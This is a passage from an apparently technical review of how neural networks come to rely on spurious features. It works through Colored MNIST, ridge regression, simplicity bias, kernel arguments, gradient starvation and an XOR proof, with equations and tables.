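Kamath and colleagues also computed a case in which the optimal classifier follows the digit whenever digit and colour conflict. Here, 10% of labels are flipped, and colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets. The classifier's confidence is 97% when colour agrees with the digit and 72% when it conflicts. Using colour lowers the squared loss in training from 0.18 to about 0.155. When the correlation reverses, the loss is 0.28, against 0.18 for a predictor that ignores colour, even though both make the same decisions.

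The justification for using colour disappears if the data are generated slightly differently. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* includes a variant in which colour is random at first, and a selection step then keeps mostly the images whose colour matches the digit's class. Colour predicts the label as often as in the original data, but only because it is correlated with the digit. Once the digit is known, colour adds no information about the label, so the optimal classifier ignores it.

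### Regression with many correlated features

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this last kind of correlation when each part consists of many numbers. An input joins a causal vector $x_c$ and a spurious vector $x_s$, each of length $d$. The label $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x_c$ plus noise, so $x_s$ is informative only through its correlation with $x_c$. The model is ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights. To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli replace the causal part by an independent one, $\tilde{x}_c$, and compute how the output covaries with the original label:

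$$\mathcal{C} = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_c, x_s),\, y\big).$$

If a truck in front of a boat's blue background still moves the output towards "boat", $\mathcal{C}$ is positive.

Without a penalty, and with enough examples for a unique solution, $\mathcal{C}$ averages exactly zero over the label noise. This is because the fitted weights equal the true weights, which are zero for the spurious part, plus an error that averages zero. Noisy labels alone therefore do not justify relying on the spurious part. In Colored MNIST, relying on colour is justified because colour depends on the label noise.

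With a penalty, $\mathcal{C}$ is close to a fixed quantity when the inputs are Gaussian and both $d$ and the number of examples are large:

$$\mathcal{C} \approx \theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_s\,\Sigma\,\theta^*.$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the whole input, and $P_s$ keeps only the spurious entries. The effective penalty $\tau$ grows with $\lambda$ and equals $\lambda$ when data are unlimited. The smallest example of the formula has one causal and one spurious number, each with variance 1, and a correlation of $\alpha$ = 0.866 between them.

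| $\tau$ | Causal weight | Spurious weight | $\mathcal{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.06 |

The penalty applies to squared weights, so it is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one, and a correlated feature can partly replace the causal one. Under a very large penalty, $\mathcal{C}$ falls again, but only because all outputs shrink. The ratio of the spurious weight to the causal one keeps rising, from 0.25 to 0.85 over the last three rows, so $\mathcal{C}$ can be small even when the two weights are nearly equal.

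Bombari and Mondelli describe the link between the two parts by the Schur complement,

$$S = \Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{cs},$$

where the subscripts mark the blocks of $\Sigma$ for the spurious and causal parts. For Gaussian data, $S$ is the covariance that the spurious part still has once the causal part is known. In the two-number example it is $1-\alpha^2$ = 0.25. If $S$ has small eigenvalues, the causal part nearly determines some direction of the spurious part, which can then serve as a substitute. One of the upper bounds they prove on $\mathcal{C}$ rises as the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ falls. It also rises with the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{ss}$, which they interpret as simplicity, since a background whose pixels vary together has a few dominant directions. An upper bound cannot show that $\mathcal{C}$ itself rises, but it did in their simulations with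 400 numbers per part.

They also prove that, if the causal features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough data, the penalty with the lowest test loss on the training distribution is above zero and lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ still increases with the penalty. Anyone who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore accept some spurious reliance in exchange for less sensitivity to label noise. With unlimited data, this reason to accept spurious reliance would disappear.

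The experiments with images mostly fit the theory. On coloured zeros and ones, test loss fell at first as the penalty grew, while $\mathcal{C}$ rose. In this experiment $p$ was about 93% according to the appendix, though a figure caption conflicts with that. For photographs of boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli treated the central square as causal and the border as spurious, and added varying amounts of noise to the border. Cleaner borders gave a higher $\mathcal{C}$ and a lower test loss. Bombari and Mondelli interpret this as an effect of simplicity, but noise also destroys information in the border, so the experiment does not separate simplicity from predictivity.

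A two-layer neural network behaved like linear regression, except that $\mathcal{C}$ stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a random-features model, a network whose first layer is random and never trained. They prove that when such a network is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when $\lambda = 0$. This implicit penalty depends on the network's nonlinearity. It was about 0.05 for tanh and 0.005 for a nearly linear function, for which $\mathcal{C}$ was close to zero. The proof does not cover networks that also train their first layer.

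### Interventions, task difficulty and capacity

In an earlier study, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) directly varied how much the training data justified relying on a spurious variable. They trained small networks to predict a binary variable $A$ from points in a plane whose position also depended on a second variable, $B$. They made $B$ equal to $A$ in "observational" examples and set it independently of $A$ in "interventional" ones. If a fair coin decides $B$ in the interventional examples, a training set with 1% of them has $B$ equal to $A$ in 99.5% of cases ($p$ = 99.5%). They measured reliance on $B$ as the relative drop in test accuracy from observational to interventional data.

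In the easy task, the points formed four separate discs, and a straight line was enough to read $A$. ERM hardly used $B$ until observational examples made up about 99% of the data. A variant that put the two kinds of examples in separate batches showed no drop even then. This matches the two-cue rule for a perfect, legible causal cue, and it shows that a strong correlation does not by itself make a network rely on the spurious part.

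In the difficult task, $A$ still determined which region a point fell in, but the regions were shaped like the curved arms of a windmill. Networks relied more on $B$ as the arms became more twisted, and less as the network grew or the share of interventional data rose. In terms of the rule, $a$ is 100% for a network that can learn the shape of the arms and lower for one that cannot, so $B$ may help a small network even when a larger one does not need it. When the arms were simple, the features learned for $A$ and $B$ could be strongly dependent without any drop in accuracy.

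In the third task, the discs overlapped, so the causal part was not enough to solve the task perfectly. More interventional data again reduced reliance on $B$, but the effect of network size reversed, with larger networks relying on $B$ more when such data were scarce. Using $B$ is justified where the discs overlap. Sreekumar and Boddeti did not compare their networks with an optimal classifier, so the larger networks may have come closer to the optimum, or they may have overfitted the few interventional examples.

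## Why does an easily learned feature get more weight than its predictive value warrants?

The weight a trained network gives a cue depends on both how much the cue adds to the prediction and how easily the network can extract it from the input. Two papers from 2020 showed this with purpose-built datasets.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers had used it to explain why neural networks do well on new data, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Harshay Shah and colleagues, examines its drawbacks. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. For a "linear" feature, one class has negative values and the other positive, so one threshold is enough. For a "5-slab" feature, the classes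 alternate in five bands along the number line, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 49 slab features across the test examples had no effect on the networks' predictions, while shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. When the linear feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity or data does not explain why the first networks failed to use them.

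The image version of this experiment uses the digit-and-vehicle data, on which all four tested networks used the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles by themselves, so it could have learned to classify the vehicles well. This result does not show that the networks gave the digit more weight than its predictive value warrants, because the digit is always right in the training data.

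Another experiment in the paper does show an easily learned feature getting more weight than its predictive value warrants. The linear feature was right only 95% of the time, while the 7-slab features were always right. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature left ambiguous. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help.

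Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs have a linear coordinate, a 3-slab coordinate and $d-2$ coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate. An informal explanation is that one class sits at 0 on the slab coordinate and the other is split between −1 and +1. If the split is even, both classes average zero, so the first training steps get almost no signal from that coordinate.

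This neglect of the vehicle can be reversed. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used the digit-and-vehicle images again. He treated the top-ranked directions in a network's weights as its dominant features and used them to constrain training over several rounds. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the vehicle.

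### Features that are easy to decode before training

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network's random starting weights already show which features it will later prefer. Their images showed shapes with a colour and a texture. In untrained networks, a linear decoder read colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. Afterwards, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the feature that was harder to decode had become even harder to decode than in the untrained network. The order may not carry over to other images, since several studies have found that networks trained on everyday photographs classify by texture rather than shape.

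A second experiment, without images, directly tested which feature a network uses. Each input had 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other 16 carried a difficult one, which requires an exclusive-or that no linear layer can compute. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network relied on the difficult one, which shows that 256 training examples were enough to learn it. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy one, although by the two-cue rule a classifier should follow the 90% feature whenever the two conflict.

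### Competing definitions of "easy"

Later work added other meanings of "easily learned". Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained convolutional networks on artificial images and found that the networks favoured features with a stronger signal and less noise, whether the feature was a texture, a shape or a colour. When an image contained two objects associated with different labels, the networks usually predicted the larger object's label. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define ease by how quickly a network would learn a given labelling.

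| Meaning of "easy" | Measure | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decodability | accuracy of a linear decoder on the untrained network | Hermann and Lampinen |
| Few linear pieces | pieces in the simplest boundary that uses the feature as well as possible | Shah and colleagues |
| Strong signal, low noise | variation that marks the class, compared with variation that does not | Wolff and Wolff |
| Large pixel footprint | area of the image that the feature occupies | Wolff and Wolff |
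| Short learning time | predicted speed at which a network fits the feature | Lim and colleagues |

Another possible definition is the length of the shortest description of the feature. These definitions can conflict. For example, a single coloured pixel in the corner of an image is linearly decodable but covers the smallest possible area. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one that combines ease of learning with behaviour on conflicting samples. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) suggest that earlier experiments used partly artificial images, where the features are clearer, because there is no general definition.

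Definitions based on noise also mix ease with predictivity, the same problem as with the noisy borders around the boats and trucks described earlier.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

The generator that Hermann and colleagues built for their reliance score controls the two separately. Predictivity is how often a feature, used alone, gives the correct training label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. For a label $y$ of −1 or +1, the generator draws the spurious number $z_s$ and the causal number $z_c$ as follows:

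$$(z_s, z_c)\mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{bmatrix}\right), \qquad \rho_i = \Phi(\mu_i).$$

The predictivity $\rho_i$ depends only on the mean $\mu_i$, through the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, so a mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%. The network never sees these two numbers. It receives a vector of 100 entries,

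$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification. It represents both a wide range of values and repetition, as when the same colour fills many pixels. Amplification adds no information about the label, because dividing by $\alpha$ recovers the original number. The other way to control availability is nesting, which passes a feature through one or more random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input, so that the network has to undo them.

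In their main sweep, Hermann and colleagues gave the causal feature a predictivity of 90% and the spurious feature a lower predictivity but equal or greater amplification. They trained networks with eight layers of 128 ReLU units on 3,200 examples, and averaged the shortcut bias defined earlier over ten runs for each setting. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, the networks favoured the spurious feature even when it was less predictive. The bias reached 0.53 in one example, on a scale where 0 means that the network relies on the features as the optimal classifier does. The pattern was the same for weaker and stronger correlations between the two features.

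Hermann and colleagues trained networks on data in which the spurious feature was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplification of the causal one. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the spurious feature. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) was enough to produce a clear bias, while networks with linear units stayed close to the optimum. As expected, when two features had equal amplification, networks overused the shallowly nested one at the expense of the deeply nested one.

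In the image version, the spurious feature was a coloured circle and the causal feature was a square. Amplifying the spurious feature meant enlarging the circle, from a base area of 400 pixels to as much as five times that, which was still only about 4% of the picture. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, relied more on the circle as the circle grew, although both features were right 90% of the time. When the circle was four times the base size, the network overused it even when it was less predictive than the square. A background usually covers much more of a photograph than the bird does, so its size alone could give it an advantage.

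### The kernel argument

To explain why nonlinearity matters, Hermann and colleagues analyse very wide two-layer networks. Training such a network is approximately regression with a fixed neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are functions of the input that it only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The trained network's output is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues.

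Call the features 1 and 2, with amplifications $a_1$ and $a_2$. The two classes are then centred at $m$ and $-m$, where $m = (a_1\mu_1, a_2\mu_2)$. In a linear network the kernel is the dot product of the inputs, and it has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, $\phi(x) = m\cdot x/\lVert m\rVert^2$. For a ReLU network, an approximate kernel has two:

$$\phi_1(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}\cdot\frac{1+\cos^2\theta}{2}, \qquad \phi_2(x) = \frac{m\cdot x}{\lVert m\rVert^2},$$

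where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $m$.

The next step is to change the amplification of one feature slightly, recompute the weights of the eigenfunctions, and compare the new output function with the old one using an alignment score. The score ignores overall scale and equals 1 when the functions have the same form. In the linear network, the change can only rescale the single eigenfunction, so the alignment stays at 1 for both features. In the ReLU network, it changes the relative weights of the two eigenfunctions, and the alignment falls.

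The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ is a derivative of the alignment with respect to the amplification of feature $i$. The first eight derivatives are the same size for both features. At the ninth,

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670}{\lVert m\rVert^{18}}\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big).$$

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. Suppose feature 1 has $a_1 = 3$ and $\mu_1 = 0.5$, and feature 2 has $a_2 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 1$. Their predictivities are about 0.69 and 0.84. The bracket is $2.25 - 1 = 1.25$, so the network is more sensitive to feature 1, even though feature 1 is less predictive. Because feature 1's mean is half as large, its amplification must be more than twice feature 2's for this to happen. With $a_1 = 1.5$, the bracket would be $0.56 - 1 = -0.44$,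 and the network would be more sensitive to feature 2.

The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide, that its kernel does not change during training, and that the spread of each class around its centre is close to zero. It also replaces the part of the exact ReLU kernel that depends on the cosine $u$ between two inputs with the quadratic approximation $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with the exact ReLU kernel and 50 training examples, but the spread was only 0.01, with one of the two means at 1. With so little spread, either feature alone would classify nearly every example correctly. The predictivities of 0.69 and 0.84 in the example therefore come from the original generator, which has a spread of 1, and not from the limit in which the theorem holds.

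The formula also gives only the direction of the bias. In the example, changing either amplification by 10% lowers the alignment by less than one part in a trillion, so the theorem cannot explain the large biases in the experiments.

A linear network can also have zero sensitivity and still strongly favour the amplified feature. The sensitivity is zero because there is only one eigenfunction, and a single function cannot change its balance. In terms of the original numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, that function has weights proportional to $a_i^2\mu_i$, or 4.5 and 1 in the example. A better explanation for the small bias of linear networks in the experiments is that the classes there do spread. With enough examples, a least-squares fit to such data makes the same predictions however one scales the features. Other conditions can remove this protection, as in the linear model of Puli and colleagues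 described earlier, which was trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and relied on the larger but less predictive feature.

### Birds and faces

In the bird experiment from the previous section, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 1,200 images. As the background's predictivity rose, accuracy increased on congruent images and fell sharply on incongruent ones. Under the two-cue rule, an optimal classifier would follow the bird in every conflict until the background's predictivity passed the bird's predictivity of 99%. But this comparison assumes that the classifier can recognise the birds, which is hard to learn from 1,200 photographs. The excess reliance on the background may therefore arise because the classifier had too little data to learn the birds, as well as because backgrounds are easy to extract.

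A similar pattern appeared in celebrity portraits with "attractive" as the label and "smiling" as the spurious attribute. This is weaker evidence because people assigned the "attractive" label by looking at the faces, and a smile may have directly influenced their judgement.

They then changed the backgrounds, with at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. Accuracy on incongruent images improved when the bird was larger, when parts of the background were missing, and when the background was grey, blurred or noisy. These results are expected if availability matters, but most of the changes also remove information. For instance, water is harder to tell from forest without colour. A larger bird adds information, since it shows more detail of the plumage. The circles are clearer evidence for an effect of size, because a circle of one colour carries the same information at any size.

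### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim and colleagues object to the assumption that classes hardly spread, because real images vary widely within each group. They study linear networks on data that fall into clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data, with its centre at $\mu_k$, and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. If the centres are at right angles to one another, the direction of each centre is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and after training with squared loss it has weight $w_k$ (apart from its sign):

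$$\lambda_k = V + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2, \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if all the centres are equally far from zero, and networks learn eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues faster. The majority groups form the large clusters, so the directions associated with them dominate early in training. The formula for $w_k$ shows when they still dominate at the end of training. Here are the weights for a majority cluster with 95% of the data and a minority cluster with 5%, both with centres at distance 1 from zero.

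| Variance within clusters, $V$ | Majority weight | Minority weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

Cluster size affects the final weights only when the clusters have variance. The minority direction then loses weight because it helps on few examples and adds noise to the predictions for all of them. These weights give the best linear predictor for the training distribution, so they don't reflect a failure of learning. The calculation shows how the share of majority images affects a linear model, whereas Hermann and colleagues study the effect of changing amplification while the statistics stay the same.

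Lim and colleagues use the result to argue that shortcuts don't come mainly from cross-entropy's tendency to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. They counteract this tendency by adding a penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, the ratios between the weights approach those from squared loss, and these ratios still favour the majority clusters.

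For real datasets, they propose two measures that work on labels of −1 and +1. If $y$ lists the correct labels of $n$ images and $g$ the labels that a feature would assign,

$$\text{predictability} = \frac{y^\top g}{n}, \qquad \text{availability} = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix of the actual network for a sample of images and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is its overall size. Availability is high when the feature's labels line up with the top eigenvectors of $K$, which the network learns fastest. (By this formula, a feature that matches 95% of the labels has a predictability of 0.90. The paper gives 0.95 for such features, so its figures seem to be plain match rates.) In handwritten digits with a coloured patch in one corner, availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven, in line with the effect of footprint.

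The results for photographs are less convincing. Lim and colleagues chose a "shortcut label" for each dataset based on a trained network's most common prediction in each group. For Waterbirds, this label was +1 for waterbirds on water and −1 for everything else. With cross-entropy, the shortcut label's availability was 0.015 higher than the true label's, but the reported variation over five runs was 0.045. With squared loss, the difference was 0.018 and the variation 0.008. The two labels differ only on the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. They computed availability from 500 images at a time, so the comparison depends on about six of them.

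The measure also failed in a harder test, with smaller birds and a network that started from random weights. This time Lim and colleagues added a label based on the background alone. The network's test predictions were closer to the background label than to the true label, yet the background label had lower availability. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, since landbirds are the large majority, and labels that are mostly −1 fit the top eigenvectors well. In Waterbirds, high availability can therefore reflect class imbalance as well as how easily the network extracts the background.

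## Which part is learned first, and does it hold back the other?

Cross-entropy training draws less and less from an image as the model becomes confident about it. Code the two classes as −1 and +1, and let the margin $m$ be the model's output multiplied by the label, so that a correct answer has a positive margin. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the image's pull on the parameters is proportional to

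$$1-\sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An image that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence pulls one fiftieth as hard as an image at 50%.

If a network learns the background first, it soon labels the majority images confidently. Those images then contribute little to the gradient, even though they also show birds that the network could learn from. The minority images still produce large gradients, but there are few of them, so the network learns the causal feature slowly.

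### The factor 4p(1 − p)

Qiu and colleagues calculated how much weaker the pull becomes. They assume that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible and that the rest still outputs about zero. The best prediction from the background alone gives probability $p$ to the class that the background indicates. Each majority image then pulls with strength $1-p$ and each minority image with strength $p$. Weighted by the sizes of the two groups, the total pull towards the causal feature is

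$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p).$$

Without a spurious correlation, the untrained network would give every label a probability of ½, so the total would be ½. The correlation therefore multiplies the causal gradient by

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2} = 4p(1-p).$$

The background's weight stops growing at this point because the two groups push it equally in opposite directions, so their contributions cancel. They push the causal feature's weight in the same direction, so those contributions add up.

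The slowdown eases as the network learns the causal feature. Let the causal part add $\gamma_c$ to every margin, and let the background add $\gamma_s$ to majority margins and subtract it from minority margins. The average loss is

$$p\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big) + (1-p)\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big).$$

At $\gamma_c = 0$, the best $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls to half that value, and the factor rises to $\sqrt{4p(1-p)}$.

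| $p$ | Factor when causal learning begins | Limit as causal confidence grows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Qiu and colleagues write that the best $\gamma_s$ tends to zero, but minimising their loss gives the limit of one half. At $p$ = 90%, the background's contribution falls from 2.2 to 1.1 and no further. It no longer changes any decision once $\gamma_c$ exceeds it, but minimising the loss does not remove it.

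### Earlier accounts: starvation and margins

The idea is older than this calculation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for when frequent features leave too little gradient for rare ones, so that the network learns the rare ones more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features of different strength. In its example, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After the points were shifted slightly so that a vertical line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

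The formal definition concerns the trained network's response $z_j$ to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ lowers that response:

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and the star marks the optimum. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that training is nearly linear in its parameters. The "features" in the proof are principal directions of the network's gradients, which need not match anything as recognisable as a bird or a lake. A further experiment supports the mechanism more directly. When a penalty on large outputs kept the network from becoming very confident, it learned the curved boundary after all.

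Puli and colleagues asked why a network would still rely on the spurious feature after very long training. In their linear example, described earlier, test accuracy after training was about 90% on majority examples and about 30% on minority examples, although the training loss was close to zero on both. The model had fitted the minority examples by using the random noise in them. After that, the minority examples, like the majority ones, had little further effect on the model's weights.

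Their explanation is that cross-entropy training leads a linear model towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A rough count shows why noise can be the cheaper choice:

- The causal feature alone needs a weight of 1, at a cost of 1.
- The spurious feature is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, at a cost of 0.01, but it leaves the $k$ minority examples with a margin of −1.
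- Raising those margins to +1 through $d$ noise numbers costs about $4k/d$, if one ignores chance overlaps between the examples' noise. For 10 minority examples and 1,000 noise numbers, that is 0.04.

Puli and colleagues prove that the spurious feature contributes more than the causal one when the minority group is small enough and both the noise dimension and the spurious feature's scale are large enough. The result also covers models with fewer weights than training examples. But a linear classifier that has to give all training examples the same margin can use only the causal feature if there are more examples than weights.

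### Parities and staircases

A network trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples cannot memorise noise, so any delay must come from competition between the features. Qiu and colleagues studied this case with inputs whose coordinates are each −1 or +1. The label is a causal function of some coordinates. A spurious function of other coordinates agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, and the remaining coordinates are irrelevant. A function's degree is the number of coordinates it uses.

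They used two families of functions. A parity is the product of its coordinates, so knowing all but one of them reveals nothing about the answer. A staircase is the sign of a sum of growing products,

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d,$$

which a network can learn one term at a time. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while for a staircase it grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues regard staircases as the better model of real images, because the training curves look more alike.

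In the first gradient calculated for parities, the signal for the spurious coordinates is proportional to $p-\frac12$, and the signal for the causal ones is proportional to $\frac12$ whatever the value of $p$. Both also contain a term that shrinks exponentially with the function's degree. A spurious function of much lower degree than the causal one therefore gets a much stronger initial signal. One of the same degree gets a weaker signal at any $p$ below 1, so a strong correlation alone does not make the spurious feature come first.

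In the experiments, a network with 100 hidden units trained on batches of 64 examples. With a spurious parity of degree 4, a causal parity of degree 10 and $p$ = 90%, it first followed the spurious function completely and learned the causal one much later. With staircases of degree 7 and 14, it learned both functions at the same time.

Qiu and colleagues then measured how long the network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the causal function on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. The time hardly changed until $p$ reached about 80%, then rose steeply. The expected slowdown, which is the inverse of the factor above, rises in a similar way, from 1.2 at $p$ = 70% to 1.6 at 80%, 2.8 at 90% and 25 at 99%. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the steep rise: the spurious signal exceeds the causal one only above a certain $p$, and hidden units that have learned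 the spurious function are harder to retrain when $p$ is high.

Simpler spurious functions generally delayed learning of the causal function for longer, but even a spurious function nearly as complex as the causal one caused a delay. On a fixed training set, the delay could become permanent, and many parity runs ended with the causal function poorly learned.

At high $p$, the network also kept the spurious function it had learned first. A decoder could still read that function from the last hidden layer long after the network had learned the causal function, even with regularisation. When $p$ was about 60%, the spurious function faded. This agrees with the loss calculation, in which the background's remaining contribution is 1.1 at $p$ = 90% and 0.2 at 60%.

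### When the causal part comes first

Deng, Yang and colleagues make the condition for the order explicit. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a small convolutional network on images made of three patches: one with the causal feature at strength $\beta_c$, one with the spurious feature at strength $\beta_s$, and one with noise. The network learns the spurious feature first if

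$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2p-1),$$

and the causal feature first if $\beta_c > \beta_s$, even when the groups are unbalanced. At $p$ = 95%, the spurious feature has to be only 4% stronger than the causal one to win, while at $p$ = 60% it has to be 71% stronger. The cubes come from the network's cubic activation function, so the exact percentages would not carry over to other networks.

In this model, a small advantage quickly becomes a large one because a feature's growth per step is proportional to the square of its current size. If two features start at the same size and one has twice the growth constant, the slower one has only about doubled by the time the faster one becomes large. When the spurious feature is the faster one, the network at that point classifies every image by it, so its accuracy is $p$ and its worst-group accuracy is zero. The theorem covers only this early stage, so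 it does not establish whether the causal feature catches up.

On Waterbirds, the classifier seems to learn the background first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 and recorded its average output during training for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird alone. But a bird without a background looks unlike any training image, so part of the difference may come from how they separated the bird from the background.

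Colour has a similar head start over shape in Colored MNIST. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that, at $p$ = 90%, the difference between the average red and average green images explains 25.4% of the pixel variance, and the difference between the average images of the two digit classes explains 16.6%. The true gap is larger because the two digit classes also differ in average colour, which by itself would account for about 0.8² × 25.4% = 16.3% of the variance, leaving almost nothing for shape.

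### A proof for XOR with a linear shortcut

The calculations above either assume that the network has already learned the spurious feature or stop once it has. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the whole process from random weights. Each input has $d$ coordinates of −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are the same (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), so neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The third coordinate is the spurious cue and equals the label with probability $p$. The paper describes this correlation by the minority share $\lambda = 1-p$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger correlation. A two-layer ReLU network trains on fresh batches with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

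Training passes through three phases. In phase Ia, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, and the two then reinforce each other. In phase Ib, the spurious weight grows exponentially. The causal weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but from starting values smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals the value of the spurious cue on nearly all inputs.

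Phase II takes up most of the training. The change in the spurious weight $w$ at each step is now roughly

$$\eta\, w\,\big(p - \sigma(\bar\gamma)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar\gamma$ is the typical margin on majority examples. Growth slows as the network becomes more confident, and it would stop when $\sigma(\bar\gamma) = p$, the same point at which the two groups' pulls cancel in the derivation by Qiu and colleagues. Meanwhile, the large majority margins suppress the growth of the causal weights by a factor of about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$.

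The main theorem considers a network after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if there were no spurious cue. With high probability,

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

for a large constant $C$. As the dimension grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0.

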